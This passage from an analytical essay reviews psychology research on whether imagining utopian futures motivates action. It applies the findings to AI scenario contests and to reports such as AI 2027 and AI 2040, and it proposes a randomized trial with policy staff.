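A second experiment, with 288 people, found an effect that doesn't have this problem. Participants who had imagined the green city were more likely than the others to say they would take actions such as signing an environmental petition. That question favours the green city, because people inspired by the robot city wouldn't show it by signing such a petition. The researchers also asked how much participants wanted to improve the economy, a question that might have favoured the robot city, and found no difference.

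Participants thought ordinary people could do more to bring about the green city, and those who thought so also cared more about improving the environment. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people expect advanced technology to arrive whatever they do, or think that only scientists can contribute to it. This is a problem for most AI scenarios. A nurse who likes the green city can join a local campaign, but it is hard to say what she could do to help align a superintelligence.

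People in the first experiment also saw the robot city as less warm than their own everyday lives. One viewer had much the same complaint about the Foresight Institute's film set in 2035.

### Fantasies that lower energy

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied people's hopes for themselves rather than for society. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reviews her earlier finding that students who had more positive fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person within five months. Similar patterns appeared among people looking for work, trying to lose weight or recovering from hip surgery. People may fantasise more when they are doing little to reach a goal, so these studies don't show that the fantasies caused the failures.

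To test the cause, Kappes and Oettingen had 164 female students imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined looking good and being admired by everyone, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. They measured the students' systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort. It fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The fantasy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation, an effect Kappes and Oettingen called rather small.

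In another of their experiments, 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning, with everything going well, felt less energetic afterward than those who imagined things going badly. Kappes and Oettingen suggest that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, so they relax as if they had already achieved it.

Oettingen's remedy is "mental contrasting", in which people imagine the future they want and then think about what stands in the way. For example, a student imagines passing an exam, then remembers that she watches television every evening. *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001) reported that contrasting made people strongly committed to goals they expected to reach but weakly committed to goals they expected to miss. People who only fantasised, or only thought about the present, were moderately committed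 either way.

Fernando and colleagues think this may explain why a utopia alone was enough in their experiments. People asked to describe an ideal society may compare it with their own unprompted, whereas people who imagine being admired in new shoes may not think about blisters. The two sets of studies also measured different things, and someone can feel relaxed while still reporting a strong intention to volunteer.

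### How reliable is mental contrasting?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 trials with 15,907 people. Participants who used mental contrasting with an if-then plan, such as "if I reach for the remote control, I will open my textbook", did better at reaching their goals by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Correcting for small or disappointing trials that may have gone unpublished reduced the figure to 0.24.

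The two largest trials, both of online courses, included 87 percent of all participants and found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. The average is higher because it gives the many small trials a lot of weight. Kizilcec and Cohen, who ran the two large trials, found that the exercise helped people in individualist cultures finish their courses. But Kizilcec and other colleagues later tested several brief interventions on 269,169 students in 247 online courses. According to *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*, prompts to make a plan, which had earlier raised completion by 29 percent among committed students, had minimal impact at this scale.

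Few studies have tried to repeat the laboratory work. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2012 study by Kappes and others, which failed. Among people with low expectations of success, the effect of mental contrasting did not differ significantly from that of an irrelevant task. This leaves open whether mental contrasting helps people who expect to succeed.

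Other kinds of imagination also seem to help. In a broader analysis of 123 results from 5,685 people, Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that mentally simulating future scenarios changed behaviour by 0.49 standard deviations on average. So picturing the future doesn't generally make people lazy. Oettingen warns about idealised fantasies, in which everything goes smoothly.

Whether people can control the outcome probably matters too. Clayton McClure (2022), in *Controllability is key*, found that mental contrasting did not have its usual motivating effect on goals related to Covid, which people could do little about. Most readers of an AI scenario have even less control over superintelligence.

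### Designing a contest around these results

The timelines in the 2045 contest and *AI 2040* run forwards, so readers meet the present first and the utopia last, the order that had no effect on willingness to act in the experiment. Organisers could put the day in 2045 first and follow it with today's obstacles. The evidence for this is one small experiment, but the change would be easy to make.

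Contest organizers could also ask entrants to name something an official and an ordinary voter could each do this year. In a story about chip inspections, the official might draft a rule requiring companies to declare large purchases, and the voter might ask a candidate whether she supports it. People could take these small steps without believing they can influence a summit between presidents.

Honesty about the odds might discourage some readers. *AI 2040* gives Plan A poor odds, and people who contrast such odds with a wonderful future may decide to work on something else, which could be sensible. But readers who only want to know whether their own effort would help need a different number, such as how much a successful campaign for chip inspections would raise the chance of an agreement.

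A contest may also affect its entrants more than its readers. The participants in *Functions of Utopia* and the entrants in the 2045 contest all wrote their own visions. If the effect depends on writing, a course that teaches 10,000 people to write a page each could achieve more than an excellent film with 10,000 viewers.

### Tracing effects outside the laboratory

Reading a scenario is different from citing it, and citing it is different from making a decision that one would otherwise not have made. The last is the hardest to prove, because officials hear many arguments and a scenario may only confirm what they already thought. Evidence for four of the projects reaches different levels:

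| Project | Reported effect | Who reported it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit | Several policy initiatives; two papers on AI with a duty to its user | The organisers | Changed what the organisers worked on |
| 2045 contest | A podcast series on eight winning worlds | The organisers | Gave the organisers material for the public |
| *AI 2027* | The US vice president read it and was worried | The vice president | Reached and worried a powerful reader |
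| *AI 2040* | Feedback led to new proposals for regulation within the US | Kokotajlo | Changed the authors' own plan |

The most interesting claim is about the 2019 meeting. In its launch post for the 2045 contest, the Future of Life Institute wrote that several of its current policy initiatives began there, but did not name them. On the podcast, Aguirre gave the example of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty to their users. His account is fairly good evidence that the meeting changed the institute's work, although he was promoting worldbuilding at the time and the idea had led to two papers, not a law.

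We can't infer much about contests from this success. People at the summit could question an idea on the spot and decide who would work on it. In a contest, a staff member has to notice the idea in a written entry, and the entry's author may never hear from them.

The clearest product of the 2045 contest is the podcast series of 2023. It fits the institute's hope of reaching a wider public, but the number of episodes isn't evidence that listeners became more hopeful or did anything differently. To credit the contest with a policy, the institute would have to say which entry the idea came from, who took it up and what they did with it. Yass's proposal to ask an AI what it expects to happen after its release is unusual, so a research grant for it might well be traceable to "To Light". A grant for prediction markets would be harder to trace because the idea could have come from many other sources.

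### What decision-makers did with AI 2027 and AI 2040

According to the Croatian news site tportal, J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and was seriously worried by it. Few scenario writers reach a reader with so much power. But worry could lead him to regulate AI companies or to help them beat China, and only the first would resemble what Plan A recommends. His remark alone doesn't show that the scenario changed any of his decisions.

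tportal also reports Kokotajlo's view that people in the technology industry now often discuss as realistic some of the estimates in *AI 2027* that had sounded exaggerated when it came out. The scenario may have helped to make them respectable. Rapid progress in AI could have done so without it, and people in the industry saw that progress at first hand.

*AI 2040* came out fifteen months after *AI 2027*, so it has had much less time to influence anyone. By the time Semafor wrote about it, people who want faster AI development had already criticised it. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to dislike it too, especially its proposal that they give the public access to advanced models they now use only for internal testing.

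He doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan straight away, either. He told journalists that at some point an American president will panic about AI, and he hopes that by then terms like "Plan A" will already be part of public debate. Officials may ignore the plan for years and then suddenly need it, so nobody can yet say whether it has failed. If officials began working out parts of it, such as how to inspect a data centre, that would be a better early sign of its influence than press coverage.

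Even if governments do something that resembles Plan A, the plan may not be the reason. Semafor's column mentioned that China's top diplomat had said a month earlier that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for AI cooperation. The diplomat probably spoke before Kokotajlo's team published the plan, but someone who saw only the two headlines might credit the team.

In two of the four cases, the people who changed their plans had organised or written the scenarios. This fits the suggestion that making a scenario affects people more than reading one does. But it may just reflect who was asked, since organisers know why they changed their own plans and rarely know why a minister changed theirs.

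### Fear or hope

When Semafor's columnist suggested that prosperity might be a better sales pitch than fear, Kokotajlo replied that persuasion wasn't the goal, and added, "Probably we'll tick off a lot of people due to clumsy framing". Neither his reply nor the reception of his two scenarios can settle whether hope persuades people better. *AI 2040* differs from *AI 2027* in timing and proposals as well as mood, and many people who read it were already worried by *AI 2027*.

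Research on climate change is a fairer comparison. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, ran two experiments with 413 and 440 people who accepted that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. Some imagined a future in which people had dealt with the problem, others imagined one in which they hadn't, and a control group imagined neither. In both experiments, imagining the good future made people more hopeful, which strengthened their intention to take part in collective action. Imagining the bad future also strengthened that intention by making people more afraid, but this effect was clear only in the second experiment.

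A scenario's effect through one emotion is only part of its total effect. Describing a good future might also calm people's fears, and describing a bad one might destroy their hope. If a hopeful story adds 0.3 points to people's intention to act by raising hope but takes away 0.2 by reducing fear, it raises their intention by only 0.1 overall.

Three studies in Panayiotou's *(Im)possible Worlds* (2020) found that utopias feel more distant than dystopias, apparently because people come across more dystopias. This supports the complaint behind the 2045 contest and the Future Vision XPRIZE. If the explanation is right, a steady supply of hopeful stories might make a good future feel nearer, though one film probably wouldn't.

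Panayiotou's other results are less encouraging. Imagining an ideal world made liberals more critical of the existing political system and conservatives more supportive of it, although this difference disappeared in studies just before national elections. People with idealistic beliefs about social change were also more supportive of violence against other groups, and three experiments only partly confirmed that the beliefs were the cause. A contest entry about online nations is unlikely to lead to violence, but these results give at least some support to Popper's worry about utopias. Organisers who want a story to motivate people should also consider which actions it might encourage.

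### A trial with policy staff

Researchers could test this on people whose choices matter by recruiting legislative aides and civil servants who work on technology, and randomly assigning each one a hopeful scenario, a warning scenario or a plain brief. Officials will take part in such studies, as transport planners did in the workshops run by Phadnis and colleagues.

The three documents should be equally long and contain the same facts and policy options. Otherwise, the readers of one document might act differently just because they had learned more. For instance, all three could explain how inspectors would count AI chips. In the hopeful scenario, countries accept the inspections and avoid a race, while in the warning they refuse and lose control of their AI, and the brief only describes how the inspections work.

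A month later, the researchers would offer everyone an hour-long briefing on AI policy and record who came. Attending takes time, so it is better evidence than a stated intention. After six months, participants could list the AI memos, questions and amendments they had worked on, and graders who didn't know which document each person had read would assess them.

The trial should also check whether hope distorts judgement, because readers of the hopeful scenario might be the most active group but also the worst at choosing what to do. Participants could divide an imaginary $10 million among several policies, one of which works only if alignment is easy. If readers of the hopeful scenario gave that policy more than readers of the brief did, the result would support kokotajlod's objection to "easy mode".

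With 136 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.34, the size reported in *Functions of Utopia*. That is also enough people to detect a rise in attendance from 20 to 35 percent. But colleagues talk to each other, so everyone in an office should get the same document. If four people took part from each office and their answers were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the trial would need 1.3 times as many people (1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 177 in each of the three groups and 531 in total.

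A trial with 531 participants could miss a small effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1, close to the results of the big online-course trials, would take more than eleven times as many people, and there may not be that many policy staff working on AI. But organisers who expect a story to change history presumably hope for a larger effect. Paying each participant $100, or donating it to charity if officials can't accept it, would cost $53,100, about half the prize money the Future of Life Institute advertised for the 2045 contest.
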